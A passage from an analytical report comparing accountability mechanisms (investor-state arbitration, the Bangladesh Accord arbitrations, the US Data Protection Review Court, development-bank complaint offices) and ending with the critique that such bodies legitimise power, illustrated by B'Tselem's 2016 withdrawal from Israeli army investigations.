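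This argument justifies protecting foreigners from expropriation, but it does not explain why companies should be the only foreigners with a binding remedy. Unlike villagers, companies can protect themselves by buying political-risk insurance, charging more for investing in a risky country, or staying away. Supporters also claim that the treaties bring investment to poor countries, but there is no conclusive evidence of this, according to Inside Climate News' *Latest Twist in Chevron’s Amazon Pollution Saga*.

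Critics say the threat of a large claim discourages governments from regulating in the public interest. A list UNCTAD published in September 2025 includes claims over the Dutch ban on burning coal for electricity, Alberta's plan to phase out coal power, Germany's coal phase-out and Queensland's refusal to permit a coal project. By then, no investor had won an award in these cases. The companies had discontinued the Dutch cases, tribunals had dismissed two Canadian ones for lack of jurisdiction, and the others were pending. This is reassuring about the arbitrators, but ministers may still drop a policy because they cannot risk a claim for billions, and policies that governments never adopted are hard to count. Not all claims come from polluters. Investors, many of them in solar power, brought at least 51 cases against Spain after it cut renewable-energy subsidies, and won 31 of the 43 that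 had concluded by the end of 2024.

Defending a claim is expensive for a government even when it wins. *Process & Power Imbalances Exposed*, from CCSI, a research centre at Columbia University, criticises crushing legal costs and losing investors who do not pay the costs that tribunals award to governments. A government with many cases has to keep hiring specialist lawyers, and the expense is hardest on poor governments.

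The treaties also impose few duties on investors. Nearly two-thirds of those signed since 2021 contain provisions on responsible investment, but most of these provisions bind only governments. About 9 per cent of the treaties signed since 2011 have a provision addressed directly to investors. A company can therefore sue for fair treatment under a treaty that imposes no duties on it.

Governments have begun to narrow the system. Of the treaties signed since 2021, 42 per cent provide only for disputes between governments, and three-quarters of those that still protect investors include an exception for good-faith measures in the public interest. But 85 per cent of the treaties now in force were signed in 2010 or earlier, and most new claims rely on these older treaties.

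### The reform talks at UNCITRAL

Governments have been negotiating changes to investor-state arbitration in UNCITRAL's Working Group III since 2017 and plan to finish in 2027. In January 2026 they agreed on a broad scope for counterclaims, which a government brings against an investor that has sued it. They also reached a compromise on making investors disclose who pays for their lawsuits. They made little progress on who should bear legal costs and put off the question of how to calculate damages, according to IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow*.

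In March, delegates turned to the most ambitious proposals, a permanent tribunal and a permanent appellate tribunal. The first would have its own judges, ending the practice of each side choosing an arbitrator, and the second would give governments a way to correct legal errors. Both proposals were still in draft, and delegates were discussing what kinds of dispute the tribunals should hear. ICLRC's *Progress of ISDS Reform* reports that they had only given some parts of the texts a first reading. The UN General Assembly has given the group an extra week of meetings in both 2026 and 2027 to finish. Delegates met again in Ninh Binh, Vietnam, from 7 to 9 September 2026, according to IOMed (2026), an intergovernmental mediation organisation that attended as an observer.

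The main proposals concern how tribunals should decide investors' claims. They would not let people living near an investment bring claims, although broader counterclaims against investors might help these people indirectly.

### Counterclaims on behalf of the public

The best-known human rights counterclaim is in *Urbaser v. Argentina*. Urbaser, a Spanish company, held shares in a business that supplied water and sewerage to poor suburbs of Buenos Aires. The business failed after Argentina's financial crisis, and Urbaser blamed the government's emergency measures. Argentina counterclaimed that the company had not made the investment it promised and had violated the residents' human right to water.

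In 2016 the ICSID tribunal ruled that it could hear this counterclaim, because the treaty between Spain and Argentina let either the investor or the state bring a dispute. It also rejected the idea that companies can never have obligations under international law. But it dismissed the claim, reasoning that the right to water requires governments to provide water, and that a company takes on such a duty only through its contract. The residents got nothing from the ruling, though later tribunals can use its findings on jurisdiction and company obligations.

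Ecuador has done better with counterclaims under its own environmental law. Tribunals ordered two foreign oil companies to pay Ecuador for damage in the Amazon, Burlington about $42 million in 2017 and Perenco about $54 million in 2019. But each company won a much larger sum from Ecuador in the same case. A government can bring a counterclaim only after an investor has sued it. The government decides what to ask for and receives the money, and it is not obliged to spend any of it on the people who live near the pollution.

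### Binding arbitration for workers

People harmed by companies could bring their own claims to binding arbitration if the companies agreed. The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, which a group of lawyers and academics published in 2019, provide a procedure for this. They adapt UNCITRAL's arbitration rules to disputes in which one side has much less money and may fear reprisals. For instance, they let arbitrators protect witnesses and make more of the proceedings public. The company must still consent to arbitration, as governments do in investment treaties. A company has little reason to agree once it is accused of abuse, so it usually has to commit earlier, in a contract.

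After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, fashion brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, which covered factories employing about 2.5 million workers. The brands promised to make their suppliers repair dangerous buildings by fixed deadlines and to offer them commercial terms that made the repairs affordable. If a brand broke these promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and enforce the award under the New York Convention, the treaty that Chevron is now using against Ecuador.

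In 2016 two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought arbitration cases under the Bangladesh Accord against two leading brands. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and of not helping them to afford the work. As in an investment case, each side appointed an arbitrator, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration administered the proceedings. In 2017 the tribunal rejected the brands' attempt to stop the cases at the outset, a decision IndustriALL welcomed in *Bangladesh Accord’s binding arbitration process scores legal win*.

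Both brands then settled. The second agreed to pay $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union-run fund to support workers (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Unions reach second settlement under Bangladesh Accord with an apparel brand*). The tribunal closed the cases on 17 July 2018 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018). The unions said both brands had met all the terms (IndustriALL, 2018).

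The repairs cost the brand about $13,000 per factory, far less than the awards that investors win. The brands' names remain secret, so customers cannot hold them to account, and the tribunal never ruled on whether they had broken the Accord. The brands settled after failing to stop the cases, probably because they faced the threat of a binding award. A company that refuses to mediate at a National Contact Point does not face that threat.

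The Accord shows that people harmed by foreign companies can get binding redress, though much had to be in place first. The workers had unions with lawyers and international allies, and the brands signed while a disaster had put their labels in the news. The villagers of Lago Agrio had no contract with Texaco, which was drilling in a remote forest and had much less reason to offer them one.

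## The United States Data Protection Review Court

The Data Protection Review Court hears complaints from foreigners who believe American intelligence agencies handled their personal data unlawfully. Of the seven channels, it is the only one a dominant state built to review its own treatment of people abroad. The United States created it in 2022, after European judges had twice struck down the arrangements under which companies sent personal data from Europe to the United States.

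### Two European judgments

Since 1995 the EU has generally prohibited companies from sending personal data abroad, so that they cannot avoid European privacy rules by storing it elsewhere. The main exception is for countries whose protections the European Commission has found essentially equivalent to the EU's, a finding called an adequacy decision. The Commission first accepted the United States in 2000, under an arrangement called Safe Harbour. The European Court of Justice annulled that decision in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in July 2020, in cases brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. Both times the court found that American surveillance practices fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

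Redress mattered especially in the second judgment. Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy before an independent tribunal. Privacy Shield had offered Europeans an ombudsperson in the US State Department, who could not bind the intelligence agencies. According to the Commission's 2023 decision, which Lexaris reproduces, the court concluded that Europeans could not take their case to any body with guarantees equivalent to those of Article 47.

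Transfers continued after the judgment, but they became legally risky. Most companies fell back on Commission-approved model contracts and their own assessments of the law in the destination country. The law firm Goodwin (2022) reported that growing enforcement and litigation, some of it over Google Analytics, had raised doubts about how long this arrangement could last. According to the American announcement of a replacement, which appears in ComplexDiscovery's *Protecting Personal Data*, the economic relationship that depended on these data flows was worth $7.1 trillion.

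As in the Kadi case, European judges had no power over the institution they were worried about, but they could make it harder for Europeans to cooperate with it. A state that dominated AI might not face such pressure. President Joe Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a new deal in March 2022. That October, Biden signed Executive Order 14086, and the attorney general set up the Data Protection Review Court by regulation. The Commission adopted its third adequacy decision, for the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023.

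### From complaint to reply

A journalist in Lyon who suspects that an American agency has unlawfully collected her emails must complain through France's data protection authority, not directly to the US government. The authority checks her identity and whether her complaint meets the order's requirements, then forwards it to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the Director of National Intelligence, the official who oversees the American intelligence agencies. The officer investigates the complaint and decides what the agency must do about any violation.

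The violation must be of American law, such as the Constitution, the surveillance statutes or the 2022 order. It must also have harmed her privacy or civil liberties, arisen from intelligence work after 7 October 2022, and concerned data that reached the United States after the adequacy decision took effect. Like the farmer who complains to the World Bank, she can object that the institution broke its own rules but not that the rules are too weak. The order did tighten those rules by requiring agencies to consider everyone's privacy, whatever their nationality, and to collect data only in proportion to an approved intelligence priority.

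After the officer replies, she has 60 days to apply to the court, again through the French authority. The agencies have the same right of appeal. Three judges hear each case and decide for themselves whether a violation occurred. They work from the officer's file and can ask for more information, but the officer whose decision they are reviewing supplies it. If they want to order a different remedy, they must first tell the officer, who consults the agencies and can explain how the remedy would affect national security. The judges can still order it, and their decision is final and binding, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *DPRC Resources*.

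The journalist never sees the file, so the judges choose a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, to argue for her interests. The advocate reads everything the officer reviewed. People petitioning the UN's sanctions Ombudsperson have no such advocate. But the advocate is not her lawyer and can only question her in writing. The Justice Department checks the questions with the agencies for secrets before passing them on through the French authority. If an agency had confused her with someone of the same name, the advocate might need to ask where she was on a certain date, and the agency could object that the question would reveal what it knew.

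### The standard reply

When its review ends, the court sends every complainant the same statement, that the review "either did not identify any covered violations" or the court "issued a determination requiring appropriate remediation". The officer's earlier reply has the same form. In its model complaint form, the European Data Protection Board, on which Europe's data protection authorities sit, warns that the answer will not confirm whether the complainant was under surveillance or which remedy the court applied (EDPB, 2026).

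The court has a sound reason for not telling complainants whether they were under surveillance. If it told people who had not been watched that they had not, anyone who received a different answer would know they had been. A foreign spy could then file a complaint to find out whether U.S. intelligence agencies had noticed him.

But the reply also makes the mechanism almost impossible to test from outside, because complainants would get the same letters whether the court upheld every complaint or none. Outsiders can work out a success rate for the Ombudsperson, since petitioners know they are on a list and when they have come off it. The journalist cannot tell whether she won. If the court ordered an agency to delete her emails, neither she nor the French authority could check that the agency had done so.

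Complainants may learn a little more over time. At least once every five years, starting by October 2027, the US Secretary of Commerce must ask the agencies whether they have declassified anything about each complaint and tell the complainant if so. Publishing yearly totals of complaints upheld and dismissed would help more and need not identify anyone, but the court would need far more complaints than it has had.

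### Two known complaints

Nobody had filed a qualifying complaint by 5 November 2024, 16 months after the mechanism opened (DataGuidance, *PCLOB publishes review of redress mechanism Executive Order 14086*, 2024). A year later there was one, which the officer was still considering. On 30 March 2026 a senior American official said that Europeans had filed two complaints and that one was pending (Newman, *EU citizens file two complaints under EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, 2026).

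The first complaint therefore seems to have ended, but the government has not said whether it ended with the officer or went on to the court. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) describes both complaints as complaints to the court, though complaints must start with the officer. The court may never have decided a case.

Two complaints from a union of about 450 million people are weak evidence that agencies seldom break the rules, because people rarely learn that a foreign agency has collected their data. The standard reply probably also discourages complaints, since even a person with good grounds for suspicion would go through two rounds of review without learning whether she was right.

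### An oversight board with one member

Since complainants cannot check the mechanism themselves, the order relies on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-member agency that Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The order encourages the board to review the mechanism every year, including whether the agencies obeyed the officer and the court, and to certify publicly whether it handles complaints as the order requires. The attorney general must also consult the board before appointing judges and special advocates.

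Soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he removed the board's three Democratic members. One seat was already vacant, so only Beth Williams, a Republican appointee, remained on a board that needs three members for a quorum. Hendrix (2025), in *Watching the Watchers*, quotes her as saying the staff's work would go on but the board could not officially open new projects.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled their dismissals unlawful because such dismissals would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (WTOP News, *Federal judge blocks Trump's firing of two Democratic members*, 2025). An appeals panel suspended their reinstatement, and in July the full court declined to reconsider (MLex, *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings*, 2025). The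 two were still arguing their case before the appeals court in November 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026).

In September 2025 the board's staff reported that every intelligence agency had updated its procedures to comply with the order, which is useful but concerns written rules rather than what happened to any complainant. In November PCLOB (2025) announced that it could not yet certify the mechanism because the mechanism's first complaint was still pending. Williams (2026), in *International Cooperation for Data Governance*, told a conference in Venice in April that the staff were reviewing how that complaint had been handled and expected to publish a report later in the year. On 24 November the board's press page, *Events and Press*, still listed no such report. If it appears, it will be the first outside account of how the process works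 in practice, but readers will have to decide how much weight to give a review by the staff of a board whose majority the president had dismissed.

### Safeguards that the executive can withdraw

The court's judges have more formal protection than the UN's Ombudsperson had under his consultant's contracts. The court must have at least six judges, and nobody who worked for the US government in the previous two years can be appointed. Judges serve four-year terms, and the attorney general can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct, neglect of duty or incapacity. However, the terms are renewable, so a judge who wants another one depends on the attorney general, whose department also houses the court.

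noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), a statement from the privacy group that Schrems founded, calls the court an executive body whose independence rests on an order that Trump could change at any moment. Congress never passed a law to create it. Each safeguard comes from the branch of government that the court is supposed to check.

| Safeguard | Where it comes from | Who can withdraw it |
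|---|---|---|
| The complaints process and the binding force of decisions | Executive Order 14086 | The president |
| The judges' protection from dismissal | Executive Order 14086, repeated in a Justice Department regulation | The president |
| Access for people from a particular country | A designation by the attorney general | The attorney general |
| Yearly outside review | An invitation in the order to the oversight board | The president, or the board by declining |

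By May 2026 the Trump administration had not withdrawn or weakened the order, according to Scott, and it had a strong commercial reason to leave it unchanged. Scott also writes that the president can remove the court's judges. The Justice Department's rules contradict this, but recent decisions make those rules harder to rely on.

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, without giving a reason, although Congress had allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as saying that officials who exercise the president's power "are subject to removal by him". In October the court declined to hear the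 case of Gwynne Wilcox, a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board who had argued that her board worked like a court of appeal, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026). CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* explains that the Justice Department has also argued, in a case about two dismissed immigration judges, that the Constitution overrides lower-ranking officials' protections against dismissal.

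None of these cases concerns the Data Protection Review Court, and one difference may help its judges. *Slaughter* was about limits that Congress put on the president. The limits that protect these judges come from a president's own order, which the attorney general's regulation repeats, and a president can choose to restrict his attorney general. But a president who wanted to remove a judge could amend the order and have the attorney general change the regulation.

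The third objection is that most foreigners cannot use the court. Complaints must come from places the attorney general has designated, which are the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. To qualify, a country must have suitable safeguards for Americans' data in its own intelligence work and allow commercial data to flow to the United States, and its designation must serve American national interests. The order entitles a Brazilian to the same consideration for her privacy as a Belgian, but she has nobody to complain to if an agency ignores it. Requiring reciprocity is reasonable because it encourages other governments to treat Americans well. The other two conditions tie redress to trade and American interests, regardless of how badly a person has been harmed.

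### Latombe v. Commission

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament who also sits on France's data protection authority, sued in a personal capacity to have the EU's General Court annul the 2023 adequacy decision. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that it was not a tribunal "previously established by law", as Article 47 requires, because it rested on an executive regulation.

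The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. According to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*, it accepted that the rules on appointing and dismissing the review court's judges protected their independence, and noted that the attorney general and the agencies may not hinder or improperly influence their work. On the legal basis, the General Court looked at what the regulation guarantees and thought it unnecessary to assess what kind of text it is.

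The judges had a point, because a tribunal set up by regulation can be fairer than one set up by statute. But a regulation isn't permanent, since the branch of government it restrains can rewrite it. The General Court answered that the Commission must keep monitoring the American system and can amend or cancel its decision if necessary, as SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework* reports. The remedy therefore depends on the Commission, which has defended the framework throughout and would have to disrupt transatlantic business to act.

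The General Court held that the United States ensured adequate protection "on the date of adoption of the contested decision", as quoted in Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data*. That date was 10 July 2023, before Trump dismissed the oversight board's members and before *Slaughter*, so the ruling is weak evidence that the safeguards are adequate today.

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. Two of his four grounds concern the Data Protection Review Court, one on the rules for its judges and one on its legal basis, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025). The other two concern bulk data collection. He was still waiting for a ruling on 19 November 2026, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). Schrems was drafting a separate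 challenge based on *Slaughter*, and in July the EDPB had asked the Commission to review the framework because of that judgment.

Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible for data flows, replied that *Slaughter* mainly affected the commercial side of the framework, where the Federal Trade Commission enforces companies' promises, rather than government access to data. She added that companies could still rely on model contracts. She is right about what the judgment decided, but those contracts would protect companies much less if the Court of Justice found the Data Protection Review Court inadequate, because companies using them must assess American law themselves and could hardly ignore such a finding.

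More than 3,700 organisations were using the framework in November 2026. If the Court of Justice annuls it, the United States could offer a stronger body, as it did after 2020, perhaps one created by Congress. It could also decide that the effort had failed and withdraw the order, which would leave the journalist in Lyon with nowhere to send her complaint.

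## The seven cases compared

The seven channels differ widely in who may complain, who decides, what evidence the decider sees, whether the result is binding and who pays to put the harm right.

| Channel | Who may complain | Who decides | Evidence | Binding? | Who pays for repair | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more people in the borrowing country | The Panel finds fault; the Board approves investigations and action plans | Bank files, staff interviews, and site visits if the borrower agrees | No | The Bank or the borrower, if the plan requires it | 186 requests by May 2026, a minority investigated |
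| IFC's Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) | Anyone a project affects | CAO finds fault; management writes the plan | IFC records and site visits | No | The company or the IFC, in dispute once the IFC has left | No remedy at Mundra after 14 years; good ratings for mediation |
| UN sanctions Ombudsperson | People and groups on one terrorism list | The Ombudsperson recommends; a committee of states decides | What governments choose to share, and the petitioner's account | Nearly, when the advice is to delist | Nobody | 72 of 105 petitions granted by March 2025 |
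| Haiti cholera claims | Injured people, on paper | The UN's own lawyers | Nobody heard the claims | No, and immunity blocks the courts | Voluntary donors | Claims refused; about 5 per cent of the promised money raised |
| OECD National Contact Points | Anyone, anywhere | A government office | What each side volunteers | No | The company, if it agrees | Seven agreements among 56 cases closed in 2025 |
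| Investor-state arbitration | Foreign investors covered by a treaty | Usually three arbitrators | Witnesses, and documents the tribunal orders | Yes | The losing government | Investors won money in 29 per cent of concluded cases |
| US Data Protection Review Court | People in the EU, the UK and a few other countries | An intelligence official, then three judges | A secret file that the official compiles | Yes | The agencies correct the violation | Two known complaints, no published result |

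Two of these channels regularly change outcomes for the people who use them. Most petitioners whose cases the Ombudsperson has reviewed have come off the sanctions list, and investors collect large sums from governments. The World Bank Group's two offices occasionally change decisions, and contact points seldom do. The UN refused the cholera victims' claims outright. Nobody outside the US government can tell whether the Data Protection Review Court has ever corrected anything, so its design is not yet evidence for or against any explanation of what works.

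### What the successful channels have in common

Outside pressure, from the US Congress or European judges, explains why several of the mechanisms exist or grew stronger. It explains less about what happens to a single complaint, because the Bank faces no similar penalty when it fails to remedy a problem the Panel has found. An investor, by contrast, can try to seize a government's property over each unpaid award, and any listed person with money in Europe could sue to unfreeze it. The pressure also has to reach whoever would pay. Bad publicity led the UN to apologize over Haiti, but governments lost nothing by leaving the fund nearly empty.

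The evidence is better for a default that favours the complainant. The UN's sanctions lists allow something close to a controlled comparison. On most of them a name stays unless every government agrees to remove it, while on the Ombudsperson's list a name comes off after a favourable recommendation unless governments act to stop it. The comparison is imperfect because the Ombudsperson also investigates and makes recommendations, and the focal point for the other lists does neither. Arbitration awards have a similar default because they stand unless the government persuades an annulment committee or a court to set them aside. At the Inspection Panel the default favours the Bank, because the villagers get nothing if management and the borrower agree on nothing useful.

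A default can end a sanction automatically, but it cannot carry out a remedy that requires someone to act, such as building a house. To help a farmer who has lost her land, it would have to affect something the other side wants, for example by stopping further payments on the loan until she has been resettled. A default is not essential, either. The World Bank cancelled its road project in Uganda without one, because the allegations of child abuse were so damaging.

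A narrow question helps when the answer also settles the remedy. If the Ombudsperson finds too little information to justify a listing today, the obvious remedy is to remove the name. The Inspection Panel's question, whether the Bank broke its own policies, is about as narrow, but finding a breach doesn't settle what anyone should build or pay. A narrow question may not be necessary, since investors in arbitration succeed most often under the vaguest standard.

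The successful channels do not consistently have better access to evidence than the others. The Panel reads the Bank's own files but cannot secure a remedy. The Ombudsperson can only ask governments for information, yet has the highest published success rate of the seven, partly because a government's silence can count in the petitioner's favour. An office with better access would probably still make fewer mistakes.

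Of the possible explanations, secure tenure explains the results so far least well. Richard Malanjum had little job security as Ombudsperson, yet the committee followed his advice every time. Arbitrators have no tenure because the parties choose them for a single case. Panel members are better protected but have no power over the action plan. The benefit of tenure may be visible only when an institution tries to remove someone.

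No channel has had money set aside for remedy, so the cases provide no direct test of whether such a fund would help. The nearest examples suggest it would. The UN's plan for Haiti relied on donations and failed to attract them. Investors don't need a fund because they can seize property, so a fund would help most where complainants have no way to collect compensation.

The Ombudsperson and the arbitrators have little else in common. The Ombudsperson gives advice, based partly on secret evidence, while the arbitrators issue awards after a hearing. In both channels, however, the institution can avoid an unfavourable result only by taking a deliberate step that has drawbacks for it, whereas in the other channels it can usually avoid one by doing nothing. This pattern fits the six channels whose results outsiders can see, but six cases are too few to prove it.

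### Openness and power over the outcome

The channels that admit the most people tend to have the least power. Contact points accept complaints from anyone in any country but cannot bind a company, while arbitration tribunals bind governments but hear only investors. The Ombudsperson and the American review court also have power over the outcome, but the Ombudsperson admits only people on one list, and the court admits only people from designated countries.

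Institutions probably accept binding decisions when they can foresee who will bring claims and roughly what those claims will cost. In Haiti, UN officials feared claims they could not predict, and the plaintiffs' figures came to almost $40 billion. Bargaining power matters too, since the governments that negotiate investment treaties have companies to protect abroad but no comparable reason to protect villagers living beside a foreign mine.

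The main exception is the Bangladesh Accord, under which unions could take fashion brands to binding arbitration over unsafe factories. The brands could accept this because the Accord limited their obligations. This suggests that a mechanism can serve a large group and still bind the powerful side if that side's duties are specific enough, though the brands signed only after a disaster had made refusing damaging to them.

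### Remedy rates across development banks

Seven cases cannot show how often complaints succeed. Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025) provides much better evidence for development banks. It covers all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 complaints offices by the end of 2022 and draws on 45 interviews about 25 of them.

The researchers define remedy as whatever a community believes is necessary to repair the harm. Documents rarely record that, so they counted commitments, which are explicit promises by a bank or its client to correct, repair or prevent harm. A new manual for bank staff and a payment to a family each count as one commitment. Among the completed commitments, 109 were changes to bank or project procedures, 35 were cash payments, eight provided land and five provided housing. The remedy rates are therefore generous, because many completed commitments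 gave the complainants nothing directly.

Of 1,796 closed complaints, 255 (14 per cent) led to a recorded commitment and 174 (just under 10 per cent) to a completed one. These totals exclude the European Investment Bank, whose office publishes too little about what follows its findings. Complaints that an office accepts as eligible lead to a completed commitment much more often, but the report gives two figures for the share, 31 per cent in its summary and 43 per cent in its main findings. The higher figure counts complaints that offices later merged with others, which may explain part of the gap.

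*Do Accountability Mechanisms Remediate Harm?*, a chart of similar data, shows where complaints drop out.

| Stage reached | Complaints | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1,897 | |
| Accepted as eligible | 710 | 37% |
| Investigation report or mediated agreement | 495 | 70% |
| Commitment made | 260 | 53% |
| Remedial action taken | 155 | 60% |

About two-thirds of the complaints that ended without remedial action did not get past the first stage. Some of them must have concerned matters outside the office's remit, but Accountability Counsel doubts that all the offices apply their eligibility rules consistently and fairly. The drop from report to commitment is probably smaller than it appears in the chart. Excluding the European Investment Bank, more than 80 per cent of complaints that completed an investigation or mediation produced at least one commitment.

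Help from a campaign group or legal charity makes a large difference at the first stage. Offices accepted 26 per cent of complaints made without such help and more than twice that share of those made with it. Supported complaints made up 13.5 per cent of the total but 42 per cent of those that led to commitments. National Contact Points also accept far more complaints from NGOs than from individuals. Some of the difference must come from selection, because organisations with few staff will back the cases they expect to win.

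The kind of result the offices produce also depends on the route a complaint takes. Compliance reviews led to 169 of the 176 commitments to change bank procedures, while mediation led to 50 of the 69 commitments to pay cash. Someone who wants compensation therefore has reason to choose mediation, while a compliance review is more likely to change how the bank treats other communities in the future.

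In Inspection Panel cases, 284 of 412 commitments (69 per cent) are recorded as completed, against 50 per cent for CAO. But Bank management reports on its own progress in Panel cases, usually without an independent check. At the Olkaria geothermal project in Kenya, which displaced a Maasai community, management reported that it had completed every action, including five more houses for families left out of the original resettlement. Residents told the interviewers that 14 families had needed houses and that those built were inadequate. CAO monitors commitments itself, so its lower figure may simply reflect stricter checking.

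### Fieldwork in India and Indonesia

Complaint files show what an office did but little about the other pressures on a company. Connor, Haines and colleagues (2025) tried to study both, as they describe in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their book *Global Business and Local Struggle*. The team, which included Kate Macdonald and Shelley Marshall, followed ten disputes over mining, agribusiness and clothing production in India and Indonesia, each for several years, to work out what difference the complaint had made. Between 2011 and 2016 they held 587 interviews and focus groups with 1,100 people. The workers and villagers had turned to seven non-judicial mechanisms, including CAO, the contact points and the complaints system of a palm-oil certification body.

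Connor and colleagues found that a mechanism's procedures mattered less than reformers tend to assume. How much a mechanism helped depended heavily on whether it had authority or leverage over the parties, and on whether the community was united and had allies at home and abroad. Some communities also turned one business against another, for instance by enlisting a company's customers or investors. Governments were unreliable partners because they often promoted the projects they were supposed to regulate. The researchers conclude that these mechanisms make small but useful contributions when people use them alongside courts, protest and commercial pressure, but never substitute for binding regulation.

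This suggests that the outside lever matters more than most of the design features. But none of the seven mechanisms could bind a company, so the fieldwork could not show what binding power would have added. The contrast between the UN's sanctions lists suggests that design can matter a great deal when the institution and the governments behind it stay the same. The two findings are compatible if good design works mainly by turning existing pressure into a result, which would explain why a well-designed office achieves so little without pressure.

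### Limits of the comparison

Seven cases are few for testing six explanations, and they are not a random sample. All are prominent channels that left judgments, audits and annual reports, and less prominent mechanisms might behave differently. The cases are also not independent. The Panel and CAO belong to the same group, and the Ombudsperson and the American review court both owe much to the same European court. The larger studies also have selection problems. Connor and colleagues chose disputes partly based on whether they could get access to companies and communities. Most communities that Accountability Counsel interviewed had outside support, and the researchers avoided interviewing some people for fear of reviving their trauma.

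Almost all of this evidence leaves out people who never complained. Accountability Counsel examined 25 complaints through interviews and found retaliation, violence or threats in 84 per cent of them. Other people presumably decided that complaining was too risky. Intervention can reduce that risk, as it did at the Bujagali hydropower project in Uganda, where a strongly worded letter from the World Bank led its client to stop intimidating people immediately. There is no record of how many people elsewhere stayed silent because they did not expect such help.

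The comparison also misses harm that the mechanisms prevented. A bank may resettle people more carefully because it knows they could complain. A mechanism may therefore receive few complaints because it prevents harm, or because nobody has heard of it. The procedures that banks changed after complaints are some evidence of prevention, but they show what staff are supposed to do, not whether fewer people lost their homes. Development banks set up their complaint offices in different years, so researchers could compare similar projects approved before and after each office opened, provided someone had recorded how the people nearby were living at the time.

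## Do complaint mechanisms restrain power or only legitimise it?

A complaints office can benefit an institution even if it seldom helps the people who complain. The World Bank's offices, for example, can support its reputation and legal immunities. Some critics think such offices mainly benefit the institution, and that people who use them strengthen the institution that harmed them. They accuse the offices of legitimation, which means making an institution's power appear justified whether or not its conduct changes.

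### The critics' argument

Critics argue that without a complaint office, people might march, lobby legislators or go to court. Once an office opens, officials can tell them to use it, and a campaign may lose momentum while everyone waits for a finding. Villagers who complain about a dam they did not want end up arguing about whether bank staff consulted them properly, because the office can only examine whether staff followed the bank's policies. The bank wrote those policies, so it has already decided what counts as a breach. Officials can also point to the office when a voter, judge or journalist asks who checks the bank. Critics conclude that if the bank keeps making the same decisions, the complaint has helped only the bank.

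The cases support some of these steps better than others. Development banks do define what counts as a breach, and the Inspection Panel cannot tell a government to abandon a dam. The claim that complaints absorb protest is weaker. The fishing families at Mundra complained and then sued, and the communities that Connor and colleagues followed in India and Indonesia often combined complaints with protest and commercial pressure. The conclusion also needs a comparison with what would have happened without the office. Haiti's cholera victims had no claims commission to absorb their anger and still obtained very little.

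Some scholars have raised a similar worry about law in general. *Human rights organizations and the state*, an OpenGlobalRights essay by a former employee of the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, cites the legal scholar David Kennedy's observation that the laws of war have become a language for "making sense" of war. The essay adds that legality now lends legitimacy to what states do, giving the example of a Spanish court that declined to examine an Israeli targeted killing because Israel's High Court had already dealt with it.

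### B'Tselem's withdrawal

B'Tselem acted on this argument on 25 May 2016, when it announced that it would no longer ask the Israeli army to investigate soldiers accused of harming Palestinians in the West Bank (B'Tselem 2016). It had made such requests for about 25 years. Palestinians in the West Bank live under Israeli military rule and have no vote in Israel.

The army's investigators had depended on B'Tselem's help. They had no base in the West Bank, and Palestinians could not get permits to enter Israel to testify against soldiers, so B'Tselem arranged interviews, found witnesses and collected medical records. In *The Occupation's Fig Leaf* (2016), the report that explains the decision, B'Tselem complained that the army had come to treat human rights organisations as subcontractors. It also published the outcomes of the 739 incidents it had referred since late 2000.

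| Result by 2016 | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The army never opened an investigation | 182 | 25% |
| The army closed the investigation without further action | 343 | 46% |
| Prosecutors charged soldiers | 25 | 3% |
| The army took disciplinary action | 13 | 2% |
| Still in progress | 132 | 18% |
| The army could not find the file | 44 | 6% |

B'Tselem accepted that these numbers alone did not prove that anything was wrong, since some complaints may be unfounded and evidence is often hard to collect. It relied more on the investigation files. In September 2007 a captain in Jenin killed Wadi' Samarah, aged 15, with a rubber-coated metal bullet that hit him in the back of the neck. The captain said the boy had been throwing stones and was 40 to 50 metres away. Army weapons experts gave 50 metres as the minimum safe range, and the doctor who treated Samarah said a bullet fired from that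 distance would not have entered his body. The state's forensic institute could not determine the range. The file shows no investigative work between March 2008 and August 2010. In 2014 prosecutors closed the case for lack of evidence, although the captain had admitted firing the shot.

A second objection would apply even if the investigators were excellent. They asked whether a soldier had broken his orders, not whether the orders were lawful, so the system could punish junior soldiers but not the commanders and ministers who set the policy. This is the clearest example of an institution defining a breach in its own favour.

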